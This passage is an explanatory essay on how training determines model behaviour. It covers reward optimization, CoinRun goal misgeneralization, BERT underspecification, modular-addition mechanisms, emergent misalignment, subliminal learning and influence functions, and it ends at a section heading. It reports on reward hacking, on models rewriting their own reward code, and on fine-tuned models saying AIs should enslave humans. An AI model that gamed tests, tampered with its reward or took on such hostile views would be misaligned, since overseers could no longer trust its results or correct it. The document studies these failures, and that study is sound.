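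Training on one word at a time can produce this because the loss covers every position in the text, and attention lets later positions use what the network computed at earlier ones. If something the network computes at the line break helps it predict "rabbit" seven words later, the gradient from the loss on "rabbit" passes back through attention and strengthens that earlier computation. Training therefore shapes how the network prepares for later tokens as well as how it predicts the next one.

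The experiment refutes the claim that a next-word predictor cannot choose a word in advance, since one clear case is enough, but it doesn't show how often models plan. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. The 70% figure measures how well an inserted word steers the line, not how often the model plans. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are successes. Because Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, the experiment can't show that pretraining alone was enough to produce planning.

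The experiment doesn't refute Bender's argument. A rhyme is a pattern in form, so a sufficiently clever octopus could learn from the messages on the cable that lines ending in "grab it" often precede lines ending in "rabbit". It could even choose a line's last word before the rest without knowing what a rabbit is.

### What a reward does during training

The argument about rewards is that a model rewarded for X in training aims at X. This argument is tempting partly because textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as teaching an agent to maximize its reward.

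In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning, a training step is

θ ← θ + ηR∇ln p(answer)

R is the reward, and θ and η are again the weights and the learning rate. The gradient gives the direction that makes the answer more probable, and the reward scales how far the weights move in that direction.

Suppose a model writes a joke with probability 0.2 and a plain answer with probability 0.8, and its weights are the two scores that determine these probabilities. If the model writes the joke and receives a reward of 1, a training step with η = 1 raises the joke's score by 0.8 and lowers the other by 0.8, so the probability of a joke rises to about 0.55. If the reward were zero, the scores would stay the same. The reward only multiplies the update, so the step works even if the model has no representation of the reward.

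Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, built an influential argument on this fact in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He imagines a person who presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts trash in a can. Each reward strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The AI may become very good at clearing up trash and even keen to do it without caring about the button. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both.

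By this reasoning, a chatbot trained with grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" could develop a habit of supplying birth dates, including Agnes Tolworth's, without developing any desire for points.

Turner also uses evolution to answer the objection that training selects for models with high rewards. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet few people organize their lives around it. Selection for reward also favors anything that reliably occurs with reward. If a robot is rewarded for reaching a goal that is always the only red object in the room, training favors seeking red objects as much as seeking the goal.

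*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes two things that people call a goal. A success metric is what a learning process uses to evaluate behavior, and a target state is what an agent acts to bring about. Reward is a success metric during training. After training, the agent may still act towards its target states, which need not include reward.

Other researchers think Turner's claim is too broad. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the pseudonymous writer gwern, who argued that many reinforcement learning algorithms do produce agents that optimize reward. For example, a program that predicts the reward from each possible move and picks the move with the highest prediction is designed to maximize predicted reward. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to policy-gradient methods that don't rely on an explicit model of the environment. The narrower claim still covers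 REINFORCE and a popular successor, PPO, which developers have used to train language models.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Evan Hubinger and colleagues had already introduced terms for this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call the training procedure the base optimizer, because it searches for weights that do well on the objective. The resulting network might itself search through possible plans for one that serves an objective, in which case they call it a mesa-optimizer. Inner alignment is the problem of making its objective match the developer's. They warn that a system isn't an optimizer just because its behavior maximizes something. Their paper was theoretical and didn't show that any existing network had learned an objective of its own.

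In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced what they call the first demonstrations of a related failure. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end.

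The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had kept its abilities but was apparently pursuing something other than what the reward was for.

During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward, so no one could tell from the rewards which of the two the agent had learned. Someone who knew the whole reward function and had watched the agent succeed in thousands of levels could easily have concluded that it had learned to go for the coin.

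The agent went for the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Always running right would have lost it at most about 2% of its total reward, but that was apparently enough to favor a different behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins scattered across the last 20% of each level learned to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent avoided the mistake by continuing to learn from the altered levels without receiving any reward there.

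Even "go to the right" is an interpretation. Langosco and colleagues considered that the agent might be heading for a tall wall instead, and ran further tests that favored the simpler description. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem, so color mattered more than shape. They couldn't have inferred this from the reward alone, because the color and the shape always occurred together during training.

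These agents were small networks that learned from a game's pixels and began with no knowledge of coins or reinforcement learning. A language model starts reinforcement learning after training on a great deal of text, including some about AI systems and their rewards.

### Do language models seek reward?

Language models often find ways to score well that their developers didn't intend. For example, a coding model may write the expected test results directly into a program instead of making it calculate them. People usually call this reward hacking, but the term covers both specification gaming, where a model satisfies the letter of a task in an unintended way, and reward optimization, where it acts for the sake of the reward itself, perhaps by rewriting the code that computes it. A model that fakes its test results might be trying to earn reward, or it might simply have learned to make tests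 pass. Reward hacking therefore doesn't by itself prove that Turner was wrong, although some people take it as proof.

Anthropic's researchers tested the more extreme behavior in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on tasks that offered increasingly serious opportunities to cheat, then gave it access to the code for its own reward. The model changed that code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials, which Turner regards as support for his view. But the model sometimes tampered with its reward without being trained to do that specifically, and a test of tampering can miss a model that pursues reward in less obvious ways.

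ChatGPT's mentions of goblins weakly support Turner's view. If the model had mentioned goblins to earn the "Nerdy" reward, and could detect when that reward was available, we would expect it to mention them only then. Their spread to other answers looks more like a habit, unless some other reward favored goblins everywhere.

There is still a serious case for expecting models to seek reward. Turner's original essay assumed that an agent early in training wouldn't think about reward, so training would have no such thoughts to strengthen. He now admits that he overlooked pretraining, which gives a language model the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. If the model works out what a grader rewards and produces it, a high score will strengthen that approach along with everything else that led to the answer.

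The variety of modern training makes this more likely. A habit that helps a model write sonnets gets little reinforcement from mathematics problems, and vice versa. Working out what the grader rewards could help with both, so training might strengthen it on every kind of task. Turner raised this possibility in 2022. He has since added that models may learn from stories and articles that clever AIs seek reward, then do the same because they take themselves to be clever AIs.

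It is hard to tell from a model's written reasoning whether it pursues reward for its own sake. If the reasoning says that a certain answer will "get higher reward", the phrase may mean only that the answer is good, or the model may be imitating how AIs talk in its training data. The model may also be pursuing reward as a means to something else.

A clearer test would make the model choose between completing a task without reward and getting the reward without completing the task. Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. He would accept that he was wrong if a model chose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tried to influence the reward signal itself, without any instructions or examples that taught it to maximize reward.

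## Why the training recipe does not settle what a model learns

People could not tell from the rewards alone whether the CoinRun agent had learned to fetch the coin or to run to the right, and the rest of the training recipe often leaves similar doubt. A complete recipe determines the weights, but the descriptions people use to explain a model leave out some details, usually including the random seed, and these can change what the model learns. People may also fail to predict a model's behavior even when they know exactly which data it trained on.

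### One hundred versions of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and developers typically fine-tuned it for one task at a time. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same examples. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small final part that produces the answer.

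The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tried pairs of sentences with the same words but different meanings. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, where the subject and object are swapped, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

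A model that guessed yes or no at random would get about half of these examples right, so a score of zero means the model made the same mistake every time. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) explains that the failing models mostly ignored word order, while the better ones used grammar. On the standard test, both approaches work about equally well.

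McCoy and colleagues think the likely cause is that the loss has many minima (sets of weights that no small change can improve) and that a network with few built-in preferences is equally likely to settle in any of them. Juneja and colleagues later found evidence for this: the models that used grammar and the models that ignored word order lay in separate basins, so the loss rises between the two groups.

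The order of the examples matters because each training step starts where the last one ended. Suppose one example moves a weight halfway towards 1, and another moves it halfway towards −1. Starting from 0, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to −0.25. In the opposite order, it goes to −0.5 and then to 0.25. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, describe how differences like this can lead two runs to different solutions. They also complain that researchers often don't report the exact order of the data, or whether they reset the running averages of past gradients between stages of training.

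Some differences between runs are only luck on a particular set of test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation did not come from the particular questions used. Luck of this kind could not produce a gap as wide as the one between 0% and 66%.

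D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out examples similar to the training data but behave differently on other kinds of input. The BERT model that got every swap wrong had the same architecture, data and objective as the one that got two-thirds of them right, so these factors can't explain the difference. Adding the seed would complete the explanation, but no one could tell from this arbitrary number which kind of model to expect without running the training.

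BERT is old and small by current standards, but the problem is not limited to it. Biderman and colleagues cite newer research on models on the verge of acquiring an ability, in which runs with different seeds fall into separate groups that generalize differently and have different internal mechanisms.

### Adding on a clock face

Networks can also reach the same answers in different ways. Researchers often study this with modular addition, in which numbers wrap around, so that 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Experiments use a longer cycle, such as 59 numbers, but the arithmetic works the same way.

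*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, learns to do these sums. The model first memorizes the training examples, then gradually develops a general method. Its answers to new sums improve sharply only when training removes the memorized answers, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes. Until then, someone who looked only at its answers to the training sums could not tell that the method was forming.

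The general method turns addition into rotation. With 12 numbers, each takes up 30° of a circle, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Together they make 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2. The network stores coordinates and not angles, so it relies on two identities from trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The coordinates of 8 are (−0.5, −0.87), and those of 6 are (−1, 0). The identities give cos(A + B) = 0.5 and sin(A + B) = 0.87, which are the coordinates of the point at 60°. The network then scores each possible answer by how close it is to that point. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbors 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

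This "clock" method requires the network to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention makes possible. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked what a similar network would do if its attention were fixed and so could not multiply.

The researchers found that the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers. For 8 and 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), at an angle of 210°, and doubling the angle gives 420° again. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on one line through the center. For example, the midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 30°, opposite 210°. The network only has to find which line is nearest to the midpoint, much like finding which slice of a pizza a point is in.

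Doubling an angle may seem to need multiplication too, but a network can do it approximately with absolute values. For a midpoint (x, y), it can compute

α = |x| − |y|

β = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

Here α is 0.32 and β is 0.61. The point (0.32, 0.61) is at about 63°, which is closest to 60°, so the answer is 2. (Zhong and colleagues found that trained networks use a more complicated version of this approximation.)

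The "pizza" method has a weakness that the clock method lacks. Its score for the right answer shrinks as the two numbers get farther apart on the circle, because their midpoint moves towards the center:

| Sum | Angle between the numbers | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 60° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 120° | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

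The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 7 and 1, which add up to 8, so the pizza method gives the same result for both sums. Networks make up for this by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently, so that numbers nearly opposite each other on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left their pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a clock network with three circles got every answer right.

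To find out what determines which method a network learns, the researchers trained many networks with different amounts of working attention. Networks with more attention tended to learn the clock rather than the pizza, and wider networks needed more attention before the clock appeared. Many networks used neither method. Among the one-layer networks that got every held-out sum right, only 34% had arranged the numbers in circles at all. Others placed them along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left most of those methods unexplained.

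The amount of attention is part of the architecture, so a complete recipe would include it. But the description "a small transformer trained on modular addition" leaves it out, and before these experiments, even someone who knew the amount would have had little reason to think it affected how the network adds.

Later researchers doubted that the clock and the pizza are really different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the possible answers to a regularly spaced set, and only one answer belongs to every set.

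Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined hundreds of trained networks, including a clock network and a pizza network downloaded from Zhong and colleagues. At the stage where the two should differ, both had arranged the sums in the same flat disc of midpoints, which means the supposed clock network was using the pizza method. They conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

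They also studied a network that receives the two numbers in separate places. It arranged the sums on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. They count this as the same family of solutions because the disc is a flattened torus. Their results cover only modular addition. If they are right, the training recipe determines more about these networks than it first appeared to, though perhaps only if we ignore differences that Zhong and colleagues thought important.

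### Harmful answers from insecure code

The result of training can be surprising even when the training data are fully known. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment first reported in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that had a security vulnerability, without comment or explanation.

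Betley and colleagues expected the fine-tuned model to write insecure code, and it did so more than 80% of the time when given similar requests. They did not expect its answers to harmless questions on other subjects, which included claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and dangerous advice. On one set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways its developers did not intend, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Because the researchers chose the questions, these figures don't measure how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

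Their most revealing control used the same insecure code but changed the requests. *Emergent Misalignment*, their original paper, describes one version in which the user asks for insecure code for a computer security class. Models trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the assistant's apparent intent. An assistant seems malicious when it slips a vulnerability into code for an unsuspecting user, but not when it supplies one for a class.

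The summary "6,000 examples of insecure code" accurately describes both datasets and gives no reason to expect different results from them.

Other comparisons ruled out simpler explanations. The misaligned models usually still refused openly harmful requests, and models trained to accept such requests did not become broadly misaligned, so the effect is not just a loss of safety training. A base model also gave misaligned answers after training on the insecure code, so the effect does not depend on post-training. This second result is harder to interpret because the base model answered every question with code, and the researchers had to present their questions as part of a web application. One of its answers was code that displayed the message "join my cult", which is arguably both insecure and misaligned.

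Whether a model gives misaligned answers also depends on the prompt. Such answers became more common when the researchers asked for replies in the form of code, even in some models that had seemed normal before. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a study by Dubiński and colleagues in which mixing in harmless training data hid the misalignment from general tests, but the models still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the training data. A developer who ran only general tests could therefore miss the problem.

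*Knowingly Wrong* also describes an explanation by Soligo and colleagues. They found that models trained on different kinds of harmful data had changed in nearly the same internal direction, and they argue that a broad change is easier to reach through training than a narrow one. A general shift towards malice might lower the loss on all 6,000 examples, whereas a model that is malicious only when it writes code must also learn to limit its malice to code. This explanation is plausible and draws on facts about training, but researchers arrived at it by studying models that were already misaligned. Betley and colleagues say that much about the effect remains unresolved.

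### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

A careful reader might have noticed something sinister in the insecure code, but there was nothing to notice in the data that Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) used in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

Researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to prefer owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the original model, the student, on them. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. Numbers from a teacher without that instruction did not have this effect. They call this subliminal learning.

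Misalignment can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher, GPT-4.1, on insecure code and removed 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666 and 911, from the sequences it generated. The student still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as students of ordinary teachers. When students instead learned from the teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems, about 8% of their answers were misaligned.

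Teachers generally passed on their preferences only to students built from the same starting model. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which could influence each other but reportedly share their starting weights. Putting the numbers in a model's prompt, without training on them, had no effect, so the numbers do not contain a message about owls that any model could read.

A theorem in the same paper helps explain this. Let d be the small change that some earlier training made to the teacher's weights, and let g be the gradient of one of the model's number outputs. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g · d. When the student takes a training step to match it, the student's weights move by

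η(g · d)g

The dot product of the student's move with d is η(g · d)², which can't be negative. Learning to copy the numbers therefore moves the student at least slightly in the direction the teacher moved, unless g · d is exactly zero, which is rare.

Suppose that training a teacher to like owls raises one weight, u, from 0 to 0.1 and leaves another, v, at 0. If one of its number outputs is u + 2v, that output also rises from 0 to 0.1. A student starts with both weights at 0, as the teacher did, and the gradient of its output is (1, 2). With a learning rate of η = 0.2, one step towards the teacher's output adds 0.02 to u and 0.04 to v. The student's output is now 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.1, which matches the teacher's, and u has moved a fifth of the way to the value that made the teacher like owls. In a model with a different start, u might have nothing to do with owls, and copying the number would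 then not pass on the preference.

Cloud and colleagues also showed this with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The student saw only random images and learned to match extra outputs of the teacher that had nothing to do with digits. It still became good at recognizing digits, as long as it started like the teacher.

The theorem doesn't explain everything in the experiments. It concerns a teacher whose weights have changed slightly, while the owl-loving teacher had only an instruction in its prompt. It also doesn't predict how strong the effect will be. The effect did not appear for some animals, for unknown reasons, and results were less consistent for open models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

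*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general the effect is. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. The theorem does not depend on LoRA, but it guarantees so little about the size of the effect that LoRA might still be what makes the effect noticeable in language models. The paper also notes that OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether the training method contributed to the original results.

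Someone who read every number in the owl dataset would not have found out why the student answered as it did, because the explanation lies in how the numbers relate to the student's starting weights. Cloud and colleagues therefore recommend that safety evaluations examine where a model and its data came from as well as how the model behaves.

### Forecasting behavior from the data

Betley and colleagues say they expected their model to learn only the narrow task. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post, reports that AI safety experts surveyed before the experiments also failed to predict emergent misalignment. This evidence is second-hand, but such a survey is a good idea because an explanation such as apparent intent can seem obvious once people know the result.

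Biderman and colleagues contrast AI research with a prediction Charles Darwin made in 1862. He saw an orchid from Madagascar with nectar at the end of a tube almost 30 cm long, and concluded that a moth with a tongue that long must live there. Others discovered the moth more than four decades later. AI researchers describe trained models in great detail but rarely predict what a model will do. The main exception is pretraining loss.

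*From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents one recent method for estimating unintended behavior from a dataset before training on it. In a test called Panda, the method predicted that one Qwen model would show the behavior 23.2% of the time, but the actual rate after training was 63.4%. Searching the data for suspicious words or meanings predicted 0%. The method therefore correctly indicated a risk but badly underestimated it, though the paper reports closer estimates for a Gemma model. For the Gemma model, the forecast took 708 seconds of computing time, while training took 7,371.

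Another approach is to ask a language model to predict the effects of training. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a prompt that shows a model an entire dataset and asks how training on it will change another model, including its responses to unrelated questions. The predictions have to be specific enough to test. Researchers can then judge more fairly whether a result is surprising, because they can compare it with a forecast written in advance. But a forecaster that reads only the dataset would probably do poorly on the owl numbers, which mean little without the student's weights.

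Language models can also go wrong when they forecast something as simple as the loss. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) showed models part of the loss curve from a fine-tuning run and asked them to predict the rest. More information about the training setup slightly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts but made Claude Opus 5's worse. Claude's decline came mostly from 47 runs that went through their data several times, on which its skill score fell from 0.565 to 0.007. Once Claude knew about the repetition, it typically expected the loss to fall 2.7 times as far as it did, and it usually mentioned memorization or overfitting in its explanation. Networks can memorize data they see repeatedly, but Claude greatly overestimated how much this would lower the loss.

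### When different recipes give similar models

There is also good evidence that some models turn out much the same even when their recipes differ. The clearest examples come from image generators called diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Huijie Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models with different architectures often produced nearly identical pictures when they started from the same noise and used a method that adds no further randomness.

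This can happen because the training objective has a single best solution. A diffusion model is trained to recover original pictures from versions with added noise. In the usual version of this task, the best prediction is the average of all the originals that could have produced the noisy picture, weighted by how likely each one is. That average depends on the pictures in the data and not on the architecture, so any network that learns the task well should make similar predictions. Here the data and objective explain a good deal about a particular output, more than they do for most chatbots' answers.

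Next-word prediction also has a best solution, which is to give each token its true probability of coming next. Language models seem to approach this solution in similar ways. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared over 1,400 saved copies of models from different points in training. The models covered three architectures, two training datasets and sizes from 14 million to 12 billion weights. As training went on, the probabilities the models gave words came to match the statistics of longer and longer word sequences. Three factors accounted for up to 98% of the variation in these probabilities: how common a word was, how often it followed the words just before it, and how close its meaning was to the context.

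This is impressive, but the remaining variation may include much of what people want explained, such as which date a model makes up for Agnes Tolworth's birth. Small differences between models also matter more in text than in pictures. A slight difference between two diffusion models changes a few pixels slightly, but two slightly different language models may choose different words early on and then write quite different texts.

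Models can be alike on the inside too. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, trained a language model with four different seeds and mapped how its parts responded to different kinds of token. The four maps developed in very similar ways, and each kind of token tended to appear in the same region. The maps also revealed a previously unknown structure for predicting spaces and line breaks. But the model had only two layers and 3 million weights, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

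Simon and colleagues cite shared internal representations as part of their evidence that a theory of training is possible. But how similar two networks look depends on which differences the researcher chooses to ignore. Suppose two networks both place the numbers from 1 to 12 on a circle, with one circle turned by 90°. The coordinates all differ, but the arrangement is the same. The two would be identical under a measure that allows for rotation, but not under one that compares them neuron by neuron. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis point out that two common measures, SVCCA and CKA, show features drifting between runs even when accuracy barely changes, but do not identify what caused the drift.

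Similar representations also don't guarantee that two networks use the same method. Zhong and colleagues' clock and pizza networks both represent numbers as points on circles, but researchers still disagree about whether they add in the same way.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to get around this by comparing groups of networks. They make many variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether the representations reveal which variants belong to which network. The resulting score is near 1 when the two groups are hard to tell apart and near 0 when they are easy to tell apart.

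Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks that they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some networks sorted the list, while others counted the numbers. All were at least 96% accurate, but the average score between the two types was only 0.01. They then tested real language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models and Pythia models complete such sentences with different circuits. The new scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 or more within each family and only 0.13 between the families. But the two families have different training recipes, so this doesn't show what changing only the seed would do.

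For modular addition, theory can explain why the similarities arise. Training with a small penalty on large weights favors solutions with the largest margin, meaning that the right answer's score exceeds every wrong answer's by as much as possible for weights of a given overall size. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Depen Morwani and colleagues (2024) proved that, in a simplified network with one hidden layer, the largest-margin solution represents numbers with the same sine and cosine waves that Nanda and colleagues had found by analyzing the inner workings of trained networks.

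This derivation connects training to a mechanism, which most explanations by training do not. But researchers produced it after they had seen the answer, and it relies on the task's exact mathematical structure, which ordinary text lacks. It also doesn't remove the influence of chance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how the waves emerge from random starting weights by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the parts of a network that happen to start with an advantage win out during training. For sums, it doesn't matter which parts win, because every network that has learned the task gives 2 for 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock. But when networks are asked for a birthday that their training data never mentioned, nothing forces them to give the same date.

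## Tracing an output back to training examples

Training data attribution is the attempt to identify the training examples that a particular output depends on. It could link the way a model was trained to a single answer. A chatbot's answer that Agnes Tolworth was born on 14 March 1871 probably depends on different training text than its answer that Canberra is Australia's capital.

### What would change without one example

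Most methods start from the question of what the model would have done if its developer had trained it without a particular example. Suppose the training data include an auction catalogue of Victorian paintings, and the model gives the date 14 March 1871 a probability of 0.3%. If a copy retrained without the catalogue gives that date a probability of 0.1%, the catalogue accounts for 0.2 percentage points of the original probability.

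Directly checking whether a training example affected an output requires retraining the model without that example. The base model behind Olmo 3's main reasoning model took about 47 days to train, so testing 10 million documents one at a time on the same processors would take about 1.3 million years.

An influence function instead uses the finished model to estimate the effect of removing a training example. Statisticians introduced these functions in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017, according to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026). The method works out how the model's weights would change if the example counted very slightly less in training, then extrapolates from that change to removing the example completely.

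### Three factors multiplied together

Let L(θ) be the average loss over all n training examples, and ℓ(z, θ) the loss on one example z. Training has found the weights θ\* that make L as small as possible. Now change the weight of z in the average by a small amount ε, so that the quantity to minimize becomes

L(θ) + εℓ(z, θ)

Setting ε to −1/n removes z, because each example has a weight of 1/n in the average.

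At a minimum the gradient is zero. If the change in ε shifts the minimum from θ\* to θ\* + Δ, then

∇L(θ\* + Δ) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ\* + Δ) = 0

The gradient of L was zero at θ\*, so for a small shift the first term is about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, a table of how fast the gradient for each weight changes as each weight changes. The second term is about ε∇ℓ(z), with the gradient taken at θ\*. Solving for the shift gives

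Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

and for removal, where ε = −1/n,

Δ ≈ (1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

The last step is to see what this shift does to −ln p(q), the loss on the output q. Multiplying the gradient of that loss by the shift in the weights gives

change in the loss on q ≈ (1/n)∇ℓ(q)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

A positive result means that removing z would make the output less probable, so z supported it.

The gradient of the example's loss, ∇ℓ(z), describes how the example was pushing on the weights when training ended. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts the removal of that push into a change in the weights. If the curvature is 100 along one weight and 1 along another, removing the same push moves the first weight only a hundredth as far, because the loss on the other examples rises more steeply when that weight moves. The gradient of the output's loss, ∇ℓ(q), describes which weight changes affect this output. An example can push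 hard on some weights and still have no influence on an output that doesn't depend on those weights.

### Removing 9 from 2, 4 and 9

A model with one weight, θ, can show the formula both working and failing. Suppose the training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the loss on each number x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean of the data, 5.

The gradient for 9 is 5 − 9 = −4. The Hessian is 1, because each number's loss has a curvature of 1 and so does their average. The formula therefore predicts that removing 9 will move the mean by

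(1/3) × 1 × (−4) = −1.33

The mean of 2 and 4 is 3, so the true move is −2.

The formula goes wrong because it uses the curvature of the data with 9 still there. Each number contributes a third of the total curvature, so only 2/3 is left when 9 is gone. The remaining numbers resist less, and the same push moves the mean farther: −1.33 ÷ 2/3 = −2. For a small change the curvature hardly differs, and the formula does well:

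| Weight left on 9 | True mean | Predicted mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 4.86 | 4.87 |
| 0.5 | 4.20 | 4.33 |
| 0 | 3 | 3.67 |

Suppose the output is 6. Its loss is ½(5 − 6)² = 0.5 and its gradient is −1, so the formula predicts that removing 9 will raise the loss by (1/3) × (−1) × 1 × (−4) = 1.33. The loss actually rises to ½(3 − 6)² = 4.5, an increase of 4. The formula adds a second error to the first by treating the loss on 6 as a straight line when it is a curve, but it still correctly shows that 9 supported 6.

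The first error shrinks as the amount of data grows. For the mean of n numbers, the formula predicts (n − 1)/n of the true change, which is 67% here and 99.9999% for a million numbers. Removing a large group of examples brings the error back. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, measured this in an image classifier simple enough for them to calculate the true effects. The more they changed the examples' weights, the less the formula's ranking of the examples agreed with the true ranking.

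### Shortcuts for large models

The error in the three-number case is small for a language model, because one example among billions is a tiny change. A bigger problem is that the derivation assumes training reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train a network that far, and its loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that the standard fixes make the formula estimate something other than the effect of removing an example.

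The Hessian's size is another obstacle. For a model with a billion weights, it has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store or invert. The widely used K-FAC shortcut treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian with two much smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, these tables have 2 million entries in total instead of a trillion. EK-FAC adds a correction to K-FAC. TrackStar estimates the curvature from compressed gradients. The crudest shortcut, gradient similarity, leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly.

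Li and colleagues point out that leaving out the Hessian changes what is being estimated. Gradient similarity estimates how one more training step on the example would change the output, while the full formula estimates how the output would change if the model settled into a new minimum. In their image classifier, the two rankings were almost unrelated.

Roger Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, using EK-FAC. They inspected the results by eye and concluded that surface features of the text mattered more than its meaning, though more abstract connections appeared in larger models. In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary, documents supporting the fact ranked among the 500 most influential for only 30–55% of factual questions. This was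 puzzling because a model has to learn facts from its training data. Either the estimates were bad or models depend on less obvious documents, and researchers could not determine which by inspecting the lists.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

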